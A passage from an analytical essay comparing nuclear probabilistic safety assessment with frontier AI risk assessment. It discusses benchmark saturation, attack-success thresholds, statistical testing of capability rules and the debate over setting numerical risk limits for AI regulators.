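Models of AI misuse cover deliberate attacks, whereas nuclear PSAs do not usually cover sabotage or terrorism. A diesel generator fails at much the same rate whether or not its owner has strengthened the cooling system, but an attacker who finds one route blocked will look for another. If defenders halve the success rate of the most common attack, the total risk may therefore fall by much less than half.

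AI systems can also behave in ways their developers did not expect. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, two of the main obstacles to using the nuclear method are that AI systems can adapt to new contexts and that it is hard to see how they work. ONR's researchers found no established way to make a best estimate of software reliability, even for control systems with a fixed specification. It is harder still to estimate how often a general-purpose AI agent will do something harmful.

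The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In October 2025, Murray and colleagues took solving 55% of Cybench as the state of the art. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best models solved about 93%. A test that nearly every new model passes cannot show whether the next one is more dangerous. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had used the judgments of eleven experts to estimate that still older models might raise the chance of success by 5–10%. An AI risk model may need updating with every major release, whereas a reactor owner can update a PSA after each large modification and review it every ten years.

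The baseline is disappearing too, because recent data on attacks without AI will become harder to find as attackers adopt it. Analysts will then know less about how much difference AI makes. The catastrophes that most concern regulators have also not happened. PSA analysts can work around this because they have records of the smaller failures that would combine to cause an accident. Jackson and colleagues say that the equivalent near misses in AI are poorly documented. Developers could start to fix this by recording near misses in a common format, as ONR expects reactor owners to record disruptive events.

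### No design basis to check against

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the nuclear industry's reliance on both probabilistic and deterministic analysis. Even if an analyst's failure probabilities are badly wrong, the plant should still survive a defined set of faults combined with the worst single failure. AI has no agreed set of faults and no agreed rule for how many safeguards must remain when one fails. Jackson and colleagues cite a proposal to combine deterministic guarantees against categorically unacceptable events with probabilistic analysis of the rest, but engineers can give such guarantees only for a system they understand well enough.

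Anterola and colleagues propose something closer to a fixed rule. Any model that can at least sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, within a set computing budget, would need stronger safeguards. The rule does not depend on their estimate of damage. In published tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never did. OpenAI applied its own cyber threshold to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had none for Mythos Preview.

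The statistical test proposed by Anterola and colleagues needs work. It requires the lower confidence limit on the success rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on a single lucky success. But with the formula they chose, one success is still enough, because it always puts the limit above zero. The number of attempts matters more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, but fifty times in a row only about 8% of the time. A regulator would have to set the number of attempts, or a developer could stay below the threshold by testing less.

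Even with that correction, the rule says when safeguards are necessary and not whether they are good enough. Design basis analysis does both.

### Should regulators set numerical limits now?

One argument for using numbers is that verbal descriptions of risk are too vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 7% for setting a risk tolerance because its tolerance was only implicit. It recommended that the developer state the highest acceptable risk, ideally as a probability and a severity. Anterola and colleagues argue that without common minimum thresholds, developers will be under pressure to match the weakest. Murray and Barrett's team point to aviation, where American rules require that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flying hours. They add that numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If a model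 predicts a tenfold increase in damage and nothing happens, its builders have to explain why. A prediction of "significant" harm is harder to disprove because the word can mean almost anything.

Critics reply that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that detailed models built on sparse data may give a "false sense of accuracy". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed how much AI risk to accept, and that developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering to give speculative claims a "veneer of safety". British regulators faced a similar objection at the Sizewell B inquiry, and HSE then had to explain publicly the basis for its limits.

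The critics are right that AI risk estimates should not serve as pass marks, because an estimate that can change tenfold with the choice of estimator cannot show that a system is just below a limit. ONR's own accident targets have no legal force, and its inspectors do not accept a low figure as sufficient evidence of safety. The variability of the estimates is a weaker objection to publishing them. The *Reactor Safety Study* understated its uncertainty, but it identified the kinds of weakness that later led to Three Mile Island. Regulators could require developers to publish their models and assumptions, and could use the results to decide what to examine, as ONR does with a PSA.

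Anyone who adopts the nuclear figures for AI also needs to adopt the quantity they measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives ONR's limits on the risk of death as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million "per plant-year". But in the SAPs, the figures are the annual risk to one person from all accidents at a site, so building a second reactor there does not double the allowed risk. An AI limit would similarly need to cover the combined risk from all models. If regulators allowed each model to cause $1 billion of expected damage a year, twenty models could cause $20 billion without any of them exceeding the limit.

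According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, many developers now assess marginal risk, the increase over a baseline they choose themselves. If each new model is allowed to add up to 10% to the risk from the models already available, ten successive releases could multiply the risk by about 2.6. ONR warns its inspectors about this "salami-slicing" at reactors, but there they can compare the plant with an earlier version of itself. AI regulators would need to choose a fixed baseline while there is still reliable data for one.
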